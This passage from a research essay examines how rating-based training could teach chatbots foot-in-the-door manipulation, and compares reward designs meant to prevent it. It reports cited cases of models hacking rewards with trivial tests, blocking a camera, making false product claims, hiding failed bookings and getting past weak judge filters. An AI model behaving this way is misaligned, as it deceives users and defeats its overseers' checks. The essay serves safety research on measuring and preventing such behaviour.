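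If the original user wrote that he would try it tonight, that message makes no sense after a reply that suggested nothing, so participants have to write their own messages or the researcher has to cut the turns between the small request and the proposal. The proposal also can't mention that the user has already taken the first step. Since that reminder may be an important part of the tactic, a third group could get the small request and a proposal that includes that reminder.

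Suppose 1,000 people get each of the two main versions. After the small request 450 agree to the proposal, and after the neutral reply 300 do. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of:

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000) = 0.021

The standard error is about 2.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 19 points, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The 1,000 must include the people who refused the small request. Smaller effects need more participants. Each group would need about 1,900 people for a rise from 30% to 33% to be twice its standard error.

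A result like this applies only to the conversation the researcher replayed. If small requests sometimes raise agreement and sometimes lower it, as Burger argued, the researcher has to replay many different conversations before generalizing about the chatbot.

Simulated users make this much cheaper, but their instructions can determine the result. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 1,000 scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user. GPT-4o was told to waver with a probability of 30% to 60% whenever the chatbot targeted one of the user's weaknesses. A replay with such users would partly measure the effect of that instruction. Simulated users are more useful for choosing which conversations to test on people.

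Experiments with real people are possible but usually involve deception. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,035 people to chatbots, some of which had a hidden goal. Participants rated how much they agreed with a statement before and after talking to the chatbot. An ethics board approved the study, participants gave consent, and the researchers avoided extreme topics and revealed the hidden goal at the end.

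A replay could use the same safeguards. Participants might decide whether to spend a study bonus on the sleep programme, then get the money back when they learn what the experiment was about. But low stakes make the results less realistic, and Shen and colleagues concede that their study may underestimate manipulation in more serious situations. A company could get more realistic results from paying customers, but it would be testing a sales tactic on people who had not agreed to take part.

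### Whether training made the sequence more common

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. To look for an effect of training, a researcher can give an early and a late checkpoint the same opening messages and let each hold whole conversations with the same kinds of user. Coders then label the conversations without knowing which checkpoint produced them.

If the researcher gives each checkpoint a half-finished transcript and collects only its next reply, the earlier turns are already fixed, including whether they contain a small request. The test can therefore show that the late checkpoint follows up on small requests more often, but not whether it makes more of them itself and then follows up.

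The researcher should also count the two requests separately, because the full sequence can become more common even if neither request depends on the other. The table gives an invented example.

| | Before training | After training on data A | After training on data B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a small request | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Large request later, if there was a small one | 10% | 20% | 20% |
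| Large request, if there was no small one | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Conversations with the full sequence | 2% | 8% | 8% |

The sequence becomes four times as common in both cases, but with data A the model has only learned to ask for more things, while with data B it has learned to make large requests mainly after small ones. Data B is much stronger evidence of a sequence, though it doesn't show that the small request persuades anyone.

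Psychologists compare therapists in a similar way. *Development of the therapeutic language coding system (SICOLENTE)* reports that after a client mentioned an improvement, therapists from one school of therapy kept talking about it 47% of the time, compared with 35% for another school, a statistically significant difference. The same test would work for comparing two model checkpoints.

The researcher's choice of opening messages matters a great deal. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which included quiz questions in which the user suggested an answer, requests for feedback on poems and arguments, and unfinished sentences for the model to complete. The trained models often scored almost the same as the original model. When only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful replies, the differences disappeared.

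This is probably because nothing in a quiz question suggests that the user is someone the model has learned to exploit. Test conversations should therefore open like the ones used in training. Usually only the developer has those openings, which limits what outsiders can do. Good scores can also be misleading. When Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, the models did better on the public tests but remained harmful in the therapy conversations.

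Language models that judge other models' conversations can miss subtle behaviour too. Williams and colleagues used such judges to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The judges caught much of the bad behaviour in the therapy and political conversations. But problematic behaviour was still common in the conversations they let through about bookings and risky actions. In the booking conversations, the judge could even see that the booking had failed, and it had been told that hiding errors from the user was deceptive. It would probably find it even harder to recognise a sensible request to move a phone as part of a tactic.

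Comparing checkpoints shows that training changed the model, but not that approval of the later request caused the change. One way to check is to train another copy on the same conversations with the ratings shuffled. If the sequence becomes just as common in that copy, the ratings didn't cause the increase.

### What current tools label

Several research groups have built datasets of manipulative chatbot conversations. Yue and colleagues built the largest set written entirely by language models, while Shen and colleagues and Smith and colleagues recorded real people. Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had language models write both sides of each conversation in *ChatbotManip* and asked people to label the results. None of these four datasets has labels that pair a set-up turn with the later turn that relies on it.

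| Work | Conversations | What the labels describe |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 13,000, simulated | Strategies at each turn, then scores for the whole conversation |
| Contro and colleagues | 553, simulated | The whole conversation |
| Shen and colleagues | 1,035, with people | The person's belief before and after |
| Smith and colleagues | 488, with people | Tactics in each reply |

*ChatbotManip* comes closest to labelling a sequence. One of the seven tactics it labels is "reciprocity pressure", in which the chatbot does the user a small favour before asking for something. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best detector overall, found 96% of the conversations that people had labelled as manipulative in general, but only 44% of those they had labelled as reciprocity pressure. A smaller model trained on the dataset found 21% of the reciprocity pressure conversations. Both models did worse on this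 tactic than on any other.

This could mean that two-step tactics are especially hard to detect. But the human labels for reciprocity pressure were inconsistent, with agreement of 0.29 on one measure and 0.74 on another, so some of the detectors' apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. Detectors also do poorly on some one-step tactics. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) tested four ways of prompting a language model on a set of film dialogues, and none found more than 14% of the cases of denial, evasion, feigned innocence or rationalisation.

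In *CogManip*, a separate language model judges each four-turn conversation by listing the strategies in each turn and then scoring the whole conversation on 15 strategies. Its instructions mention that a strategy may begin in round 1 and take effect in round 3, but the output has no place to record such a link. On 1,680 conversations, the judge's total scores correlated at 0.46 with human annotators' scores. Yue and colleagues consider this strong support for the judge, but it allows for much disagreement about individual conversations. The judge's instructions also warned against giving zeros too readily, which may have inflated the scores.

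Yue and colleagues conclude that manipulation tends to proceed in stages, from blurring the issue to distorting information and then applying emotional pressure. They base this on how often each strategy appeared at each turn across all the conversations. However, an average can show stages that no single conversation goes through. Some conversations might begin with vague answers and others end with emotional pressure, without any containing both. A lag-sequential analysis of the turn-by-turn lists would test whether one strategy tends to follow another within the same conversation.

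*CogManip* gave each chatbot a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. Its scores therefore reflect how models behave when told to steer a vulnerable person, and can't show what the models had learned from ratings.

Smith and colleagues tried using a language model to label manipulative replies so that they could warn people as the replies appeared. The model's agreement with the two human coders was between 0.01 and 0.11, barely better than chance, so they had the manipulative chatbot write down its planned tactic before each reply and took the labels from that plan. When people saw warnings based on these labels, their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden goal. Labels for individual replies can therefore be useful, but a model that learned a tactic from ratings might not write down a plan from which to take them.

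Detecting a tactic also gives little information about its effect. Shen and colleagues applied existing detection methods to their conversations and compared the results with how far people's beliefs had moved. Eight of the nine measures had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, while the ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.14. Language models asked to predict the change directly did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. Their predictions might be good enough to pick out promising conversations for a randomized replay, but not to replace the replay.

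### When most flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if the tactic is rare. Suppose 1% of conversations contain a sequential tactic, and a detector flags 90% of these (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the rest unflagged (its specificity). Out of 10,000 conversations, it will flag 90 of the 100 that contain the tactic, along with 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

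Existing detectors would probably do worse. Most of the conversations in *ChatbotManip* are manipulative, so even a poor detector's flags would often be correct. The published results imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged at least a fifth of the harmless ones. If only 1% of conversations were manipulative, fewer than one in 20 flags would be correct at that error rate. Contro and colleagues themselves warn that false positives would probably outnumber true positives in large-scale monitoring.

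A detector's flags are much more likely to be right where the behaviour is common. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 37.4% of the replies to goodbyes were manipulative, averaged over five companion apps. At that prevalence, about 91% of the same detector's flags would be right. A researcher looking for foot-in-the-door could start with conversations that contain a large request. But the percentage found there would not apply to conversations in general, just as the figure for goodbyes does not apply to the rest of what companion apps write.

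A detector that is unreliable for single conversations can still estimate how common the tactic is:

true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 5.85% of conversations flagged, this gives the correct answer of 1%. But small errors in the specificity change the estimate a lot. If the specificity were 94.5% instead of 95%, the same flags would imply a true share of only 0.4%.

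Comparisons between checkpoints are less sensitive to this problem, because the false alarm rate should be roughly the same for both. If training doubled the tactic's frequency from 1% to 2% of conversations, the share flagged would rise from 5.85% to 6.7%. With about 6,500 conversations from each checkpoint, that difference would be twice its standard error. But training can also change a model's style. If the late checkpoint is chattier and the detector flags chattiness as persuasion, the share flagged will rise even if the tactic is no more common.

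### Tutors, therapists and doctors

A tutor who sets an easy problem before a hard one produces the same pattern in the coding table as the sleep chatbot. A replay would probably show that this order makes the pupil more likely to attempt the hard problem.

To find out why, the researcher can change what replaces the early step. Some pupils could study a worked solution instead of solving the easy problem. If they are then as willing to try the hard problem as the pupils who solved the easy one, the difference probably came from what they learned rather than from having already agreed to something. The neutral reply in the sleep conversation allows a similar comparison, since it gives the same information about phones without asking the man to do anything.

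Therapy is a harder case because some therapists deliberately use commitment. In motivational interviewing, a common treatment for addiction, the therapist tries to get clients to talk about their own reasons for changing. According to *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, the central idea is that people are more likely to be persuaded by what they hear themselves say.

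Lag-sequential analysis easily detects this pattern. In the therapy sessions that Gosens and colleagues studied, clients spoke in favour of change right after a question about change 186 times, compared with about 37 expected by chance. In the counselling sessions analysed in *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation*, patients had a 76% chance of speaking in favour of quitting after the coach reflected such a thought back to them. These numbers are partly unsurprising, since people usually answer the question they are asked. But if a therapist then proposed a treatment plan, a replay might well show that the client's earlier statements made agreement more likely.

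The client has come for help with drinking or smoking and knows what the therapist is trying to do, whereas the man who moved his phone may not have known that the chatbot sold sleep programmes. Shen and colleagues treat this kind of concealment as one of the main signs of manipulation. Coders should therefore also record whether the person knew the other side's goal before taking the first step.

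When a doctor asks patients to agree to a blood test, a scan and then an operation, the replay compares telling them about all three at the start with telling them about one at a time. If fewer people agree after hearing everything at once, going in stages may have made it awkward to stop, or the full list may have frightened people who would have benefited from the operation. To tell these explanations apart, the doctor could remind some of the patients in the one-at-a-time group that they are free to stop. If fewer of the reminded patients agree to the operation, some of those who weren't reminded probably agreed because stopping felt awkward.

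## Reward designs that would avoid teaching the tactics

A developer who finds a sequential tactic in a chatbot's transcripts can change what training rewards. The simplest change is to credit each reply with only its own rating. In the two-turn example, this favours the plain reply over the small request by 0.70 to 0.65. But it would also discourage a useful question that mildly annoys users and leads to a better next reply. Most proposals therefore try to give each reply some credit for later turns without rewarding persuasion.

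### Short-sighted credit with a forecast

MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, is short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training credits each reply with two things:

score of a reply = its own rating + an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later

The overseer can be a person, a reward model trained on people's judgments, or a language model that follows written principles. The forecast must not depend on what happened after the reply.

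Whether MONA would teach the small request depends on what the overseer forecasts. An overseer who considers only whether the advice is sound might expect the next reply to earn 0.55 after either opening, so the plain reply would score 1.25 and the small request 1.20. An overseer who foresees that the small request will raise later ratings, and counts the whole gain, would give it 1.275, which is more than the plain reply's 1.25.

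Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if the forecast equals the reward the best possible policy would go on to earn, MONA finds the same best policy as full-return training. A perfect forecast of later thumbs up would therefore teach foot-in-the-door. MONA protects users only if the overseer forecasts something better than thumbs up, such as whether the man will sleep well.

In the test-writing experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests, which a language model scored for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. It then wrote code and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the code passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards, but MONA did not use the reward for the code to train the test-writing step.

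After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model had learned to cheat. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged, while the MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary models earned more reward in training than the MONA models but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both kinds of model tried the easy-test strategy during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

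The experiment made cheating fairly attractive. A penalty for long code favoured trivial solutions, and Farquhar and colleagues prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that it would have something left to learn. In a further experiment, two agents could have earned more by taking turns to win auctions cheaply. Under ordinary training, they tried this kind of cooperation but never settled on it, so MONA had nothing to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues suspect a problem with their training setup, but an incentive for a multi-step strategy doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it.

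The camera experiment uses a simple simulated grid, which makes longer sequences easier to study. An agent earns a point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole and loses a hundredth of a point for every step. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, so the agent should earn only one point. But if the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn two.

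With MONA and an accurate forecast, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues let it take more future steps into account, it blocked the camera more often. When they added large random errors to the forecast, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but there was still a range of how far it could look ahead in which it did well without blocking the camera. In another version, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it stopped doing so after training with MONA.

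That last result is encouraging for chatbots that have already learned a sequence from sales scripts. However, blocking the camera took extra steps, which slightly reduced the agent's immediate reward. MONA would remove a small request only if the request also scored worse than the alternatives on the turn when it was made.

A developer could also choose an intermediate horizon, for example by crediting each reply with its own rating and the next one. This would reward a clarifying question for the better answer that follows, but wouldn't reward the phone request for a sale four turns later. It wouldn't help in the two-turn example, where the proposal comes immediately after the small request. Training might also teach the model to move its two requests closer together. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the effects of intermediate horizons are hard to predict, because rewards beyond the horizon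 still shape the model's behavior at later turns.

### Why measured outcomes bring the problem back

The multi-step problem can return if the developer replaces the overseer's forecast with a measurement, such as the rating that results when a frozen copy of the chatbot finishes the conversation with a simulated user. This happened in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment.

Freezing the copy stops the model from coordinating with its own later turns, because the copy that writes them doesn't change during training. But the model can still learn which first moves lead the frozen copy and the simulated user to produce a high rating. If the frozen copy always makes the large proposal at turn 2, the measured forecast is 0.625 after the small request and 0.55 after the plain reply. The totals are again 1.275 and 1.25, so training still favors the small request.

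Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of producing the forecast by safety. In the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally. A sleep counsellor with nothing to sell would then value the phone request only for its effect on sleep. Asking how useful the reply would be if the chatbot carried on is less restrictive and closer to what they did in their main experiments.

A developer could also delegate the forecast to a prediction market, but this is riskier because traders might notice that the phone request increases sales and bid up its value. The overseer would then approve the request without knowing why it scored so well.

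MONA can't stop reward hacking that takes a single step, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. In the test-writing experiment, for instance, a model could write code that looks up the expected answers. Similarly, a chatbot could make a $40 offer that leaves out the registration fee, and the overseer would have to recognise the omission.

MONA also prevents a model from learning good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for the systems of early 2025 and recommended more monitoring instead. But this limitation may matter less for a sleep chatbot than for a program that plays Go, because few users would want a chatbot to persuade them in ways that no overseer understands.

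### One rating for the whole conversation

A rater who scores the whole conversation sees the phone request and the paid programme together, and can mark the sequence down if they object to it. Nobody can do that when judging the phone request alone. But under conversation-level ratings, the phone request also gets credit for whatever the rater liked about the ending.

In the two-turn example, a rater who adds up how pleased the user was at each turn gives the small request 1.275 and the plain reply 1.25, a lead of 0.025. The result is worse if the user judges the whole conversation by how he feels at the end, because only the second turn then counts and the small request's lead grows to 0.075.

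A critical rater could easily reverse the small request's advantage. If the rater subtracts one full thumbs up whenever the sequence looks manipulative, the small request loses its advantage once that happens in one in 40 of the conversations that contain it, as long as the rater never penalises the plain conversations. However, the rater would have to penalise every conversation that looks like foot-in-the-door, including some that contain only good advice followed by a relevant offer.

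Conversation-level ratings from customers are therefore a poor choice, and ratings from trained readers with clear instructions are better. Trained readers' ratings also cost more, because each one requires reading a whole conversation.

### Raters who did not take part

An outside rater hasn't agreed to an earlier request, so he has no need to stay consistent with one. If he also rates the proposal before seeing the user's answer, the user's agreement can't affect his rating. Suppose he gives the proposal 0.55 after either opening and, like the users, rates the small request slightly below the plain reply. The plain reply then earns a total of 1.25 and the small request 1.20, so even full-return training favors the plain reply.

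If the transcript includes the user's cheerful acceptance of the programme, the rater may take it as a sign that the proposal was good. At γ = 1, the small request then earns more total reward if seeing an acceptance instead of a refusal raises the rater's approval by more than 33 percentage points, because the small request raises the acceptance rate by 15 points but loses 5 points of approval at turn 1. Hiding the user's next message from the rater prevents this with almost no downside.

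Outside raters can be misled too. Williams and colleagues expect models to find tactics that work on the average annotator, even when they can't adapt to a particular one. They cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead outside evaluators about factual and coding questions. Outside raters should still give more protection against foot-in-the-door than against plausible falsehoods, because foot-in-the-door depends on the person having agreed to the first request, while a confident wrong answer can mislead anyone who reads it.

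A developer could have outsiders give the approval score and still use what only users know by letting them report specific faults. Neither the scores nor the reports would stop the model from making small requests that people like for their own sake.

### Ratings after the consequences

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for methods that account for when people give their judgments, because a rating given too early can mislead.

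In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters the outcome of a conversation before they rate it. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and might expose people to harm, so they simulate the outcomes. A simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a second simulation produces the result, and the rater judges the conversation knowing that result. The second simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by making a product sound better than it is.

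Liang and colleagues tested this with shopping chatbots built on small Llama models. The chatbot could see the features of three products, while the user had to ask about them. In training, a larger Llama model played the user, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. The researchers also calculated each user's actual benefit on a scale from −1 (buying a product without the required feature) to 1 (buying the cheapest product that had it), with 0 for buying nothing.

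When trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, one chatbot reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average benefit of −0.71. It had learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When it was trained on ratings given after the outcome, satisfaction was 0.41 and benefit was 0.18. Simulating outcomes with the chatbot's own small model gave similar results (0.49 and 0.12), so the simulator didn't have to be very good.

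Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
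| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots were about equally popular at the end of the conversation, when a thumbs-up button would normally appear. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on immediate ratings where a chatbot can misdescribe a product. It is weaker evidence about multi-step tactics, because participants chose from a few fixed questions and the chatbot gave prewritten answers.

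In the two-turn example, suppose people rate the proposal after finishing the sleep programme. If the programme disappoints them and only 30% of buyers still approve, the turn 2 ratings are 0.355 after the small request and 0.37 after the plain reply. The plain reply then has the higher total, 1.07 compared with 1.005. If the programme works and 90% of buyers still approve, the small request has the higher total, as before. The small request scores higher whenever more than about 73% of buyers approve.

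Ratings given after the outcome therefore discourage the foot-in-the-door tactic for bad products but can still reward it for good ones. Some people will accept this because the buyers end up satisfied, while others will object that buyers should decide for themselves, even if they would be glad to have been persuaded.

The same gap appears in the paper's mathematics. Liang and colleagues want the user's state of mind after the conversation to affect the result only through what the user then does. This rules out ratings based on false hopes. But their method does not rule out foot-in-the-door, which works by changing what the user does.

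They also prove that a rater who sees enough of the future will choose almost as though he had seen all of it. If he sees N steps, the error in his comparison of two conversations is at most:

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. An error of 0.05 would still be twice the small request's advantage in the two-turn example. The theorem also assumes that the rater correctly judges whatever he has seen.

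Farquhar and colleagues object that this approach can bring multi-step problems back by showing outcomes to raters. They regard the flattery and false claims it addresses as single-step problems. They would rather keep forecasts and handle single-step problems through scalable oversight, meaning tools that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. Liang and colleagues do not reply to this objection in their paper.

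The objection seems right in principle, because a rater who knows the outcome can reward a set-up turn for its results. But the evidence is indirect. In the loan experiment, a formula converted the outcome into approval, whereas a person who sees both the conversation and its outcome could still decide that a good result doesn't excuse the chatbot's methods. Nobody has compared the two kinds of rating on a tactic like foot-in-the-door.

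### Crediting against a baseline

A more direct remedy is to value the later turn at the agreement one would expect without the set-up. In the two-turn example, 30% of users agree to the large proposal after a plain reply. The developer uses that 30% after both openings, so both earn 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.55 at turn 2. The totals are:

plain reply: 0.70 + 0.55 = 1.25

small request: 0.65 + 0.55 = 1.20

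The small request no longer earns anything for making users more compliant. The large proposal used to earn 0.625 after a small request, but now it earns 0.55, the same as an ordinary reply, so training no longer favours it there. This also prevents a model from learning the tactic by learning its last step first.

"Baseline" has another meaning in reinforcement learning, where developers often subtract an average reward to reduce noise. Subtracting the same number from every reply's score doesn't change which reply scores best, but the baseline here can, because it replaces part of the reward.

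Everitt and colleagues suggested something similar for their system that recommends posts. It would be rewarded for the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions, so it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed in 2022, generalize this idea by letting the designer choose which paths of influence count towards the reward. For a chatbot, the reward would include the effect of a clarifying question that leads to better information and so a better answer, but exclude any effect the phone request has on the later rating by changing the user's willingness.

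Decoupled approval, which Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, separates the action an agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. A chatbot might send one reply and ask the user to rate another possible reply. The reply the user received then can't systematically raise its own rating. But if the user has already agreed to the phone request, that agreement can still affect how he rates any version of the later proposal. If training adds up ratings across turns, decoupling alone doesn't remove the advantage of making the small request first. Farquhar and colleagues describe decoupled approval as similar in aim to MONA, but think it makes stronger assumptions and is less developed as a practical method.

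The baseline is easy to estimate only in the simplest version, where the developer uses a single figure for turn 2 after both openings. Any error in that figure changes both totals by the same amount, so the plain reply still scores higher. But using a single figure also removes credit for anything useful the first reply contributed to turn 2. To keep that credit, the developer has to estimate how people would have responded to each particular later reply without the turn that prepared them for it.

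If the developer estimates the baseline for the proposal after the small request at more than 40%, instead of the true 30%, the small request earns the higher reward again. An experiment can produce a good enough estimate for one kind of conversation. With about 84 people who hear the proposal without the small request, the standard error is five percentage points, so an overestimate of more than ten points is unlikely. If users minded the small request less and it lowered approval by only one point, the estimate would have to be accurate to within two points, which takes about 2,100 people.

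A popular chatbot has many kinds of conversation, though, and training tends to exploit errors in the estimates. With 50 kinds, each estimated with a standard error of five points, we would expect about one overestimate of more than ten points. The small request would become more common in that kind of conversation. The developer would also have to repeat the experiments as the model and its users change.

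Experiments also can't settle which influences the baseline should remove. A patient's agreement should presumably count if it comes from what she has learned, but not if she only found it awkward to refuse, and it looks the same in both cases. Williams and colleagues doubt that any existing proposal for removing such influence is enough without unrealistic assumptions. Baseline crediting looks more useful as an occasional check on a few large requests, such as purchases, than as the reward for every conversation.

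### Penalties for named patterns

Developers can also leave the credit as it is and subtract points for behaviour they don't want. Baldo and colleagues automated this in a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every reply against the list, and training uses this reward:

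reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

The method drops a penalty once the model stops the penalized behavior. New penalties can replace it if the model learns another way to raise its score.

Penalties improved the counselling model, which finished at 3.80 on the MindEval test, compared with 3.37 without them. Its score for natural communication averaged 3.66 late in training, compared with 2.52 without penalties. The average reply showed fewer than two of the listed habits, down from more than four without penalties. The quality of counselling also held up when the model wrote up to four replies in a conversation.

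Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply had none of the listed habits. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on their test data, but the model they trained with it also became worse at counselling, mostly through different habits. A developer who retrains a reward model to penalize foot-in-the-door might similarly end up with a model that uses a different tactic.

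Assuming penalties and thumbs up use the same scale, a penalty of 0.5 would remove the small request's advantage in the two-turn example if it applied to just over 5% of conversations with that request and none without it. Getting the right penalty onto the list is difficult because Dynalize can't penalise the phone request for what the chatbot asks later.

A developer could hand-write a penalty for the later turn, such as one for citing an earlier agreement as a reason to accept something bigger. The model might then stop saying that the man has "already taken the first step" but still make the same two requests in the same order. The penalty would have solved the problem if the tactic depended on that reminder, but if the earlier agreement was enough by itself, it would only have made the tactic harder to see.

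Some of the automatic penalties, such as the one for assuring people that an exercise won't be a burden, may unintentionally weaken small requests. In the conversation about irritation with a family member, the model with penalties asked what the person had said, done or felt as the irritation built up, instead of asking for one small thing to try. That may be better counselling, but such a question could also be a step in staged disclosure.

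### Filtering with model judges

Filtering removes bad conversations from the training data instead of giving them a lower score. Williams and colleagues tried four versions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. One gave the judge a general instruction to flag harmful replies, another gave it a set of written principles, and a third had it rate harm from 1 to 5. The fourth used flagged conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

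In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from learning to tell users falsely that a failed booking had gone through. The model instead learned to talk users out of the trip. This was harder to detect because users who decide to stay home may never learn that the booking failed, whereas they will discover a lie when they have no ticket.

Something similar could happen with foot-in-the-door. Suppose the developer trains only on conversations that got a thumbs up at turn 2, and users give one in 62.5% of conversations with the small request and 55% of the rest. A judge that removes 12% of the small-request conversations would bring their share down to 55% too. But suppose the judge recognises the tactic only when the chatbot mentions the user's earlier agreement, and the tactic works just as well without that reminder. Small-request conversations without the reminder would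 still pass 62.5% of the time, so training would keep making that version more common.

Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping at least one detector out of training and using it to check the finished model. Anything it flags would be evidence of tactics that the filter missed.

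Ordinary safety examples are not an adequate substitute, even when they make up 75% of the training data, as Williams and colleagues tried. These examples teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and asking someone to move a phone isn't dangerous.

### Keeping the ability to ask before answering

Most of these designs can discourage good conversation. Suppose a user asks something vague. If the chatbot gives a plain answer, 70% of users approve of it and 55% approve of the next reply. If it asks a clarifying question first, only 55% approve of the question, but 85% approve of the better answer that follows. A reward based only on immediate approval would favor the plain answer. These numbers are invented, but look-ahead training taught Wu and colleagues' model to ask such questions and raised satisfaction among real users.

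The table compares this question with the small request. In the last row, the later turn gets credit for better information but not for greater willingness to agree.

| What training credits | Plain reply | Small request | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own rating only | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Its own rating and the next one | 1.25 | 1.275 | 1.40 |
| Its own rating and a fixed 0.55 for turn 2 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
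| Its own rating and turn 2 with willingness held fixed | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.40 |

Only the last row ranks the clarifying question above the plain reply and the plain reply above the small request. Baseline crediting produces this ranking if the developer can separate information from willingness. MONA produces it if the overseer makes the same distinction when forecasting. The forecast doesn't have to be very accurate, because foreseeing half of the question's later benefit is enough to make up for the 0.15 it loses at first.

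Overseers will find some cases difficult, such as a question about someone's sleep that may improve the advice but also draw him into confiding more. Still, an overseer can probably judge whether the chatbot needs an answer more easily than a developer can estimate a separate baseline for every conversation. The most promising design therefore seems to be MONA with outside overseers who can't see how the conversation ended, plus occasional experiments that measure whether small requests increase purchases. No known study has tried this combination on sequential tactics.

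Penalties written for one kind of conversation could make a chatbot worse at another. Baldo and colleagues' penalty for asking several questions at once may suit a counsellor, but a travel assistant may need to ask for both the date and the airport.

### Which routes each design closes

The table covers the route through later ratings and the five routes that can operate under short-sighted training. "Partly" means different things for different designs. Ratings collected after the consequences work only where users regret the result, and penalties and filters work only on patterns the judge recognises. Outside raters and baseline crediting remove the extra reward for exploiting an agreement the chatbot obtained, but the chatbot may still respond to commitments that users bring to the conversation.

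| Design | Later ratings reward the set-up | Users like the request anyway | Model uses existing agreements | Raters look ahead | Developer selects by outcome | Model has learned a sales style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | Closed | Open | Open | Depends on the overseer | Open | Open |
| Conversation-level ratings | Depends on the rater | Depends on the rater | Depends on the rater | Closed | Open | Depends on the rater |
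| Outside raters who can't see the user's next message | Closed | Open | Partly | Depends on their instructions | Open | Open |
| Ratings after the consequences | Partly | Partly | Partly | Closed | Partly | Partly |
| Baseline crediting | Closed if the estimate is good | Open | Partly | Open | Open | Open |
| Penalties for named patterns | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Open | Partly |
| Filtering with model judges | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
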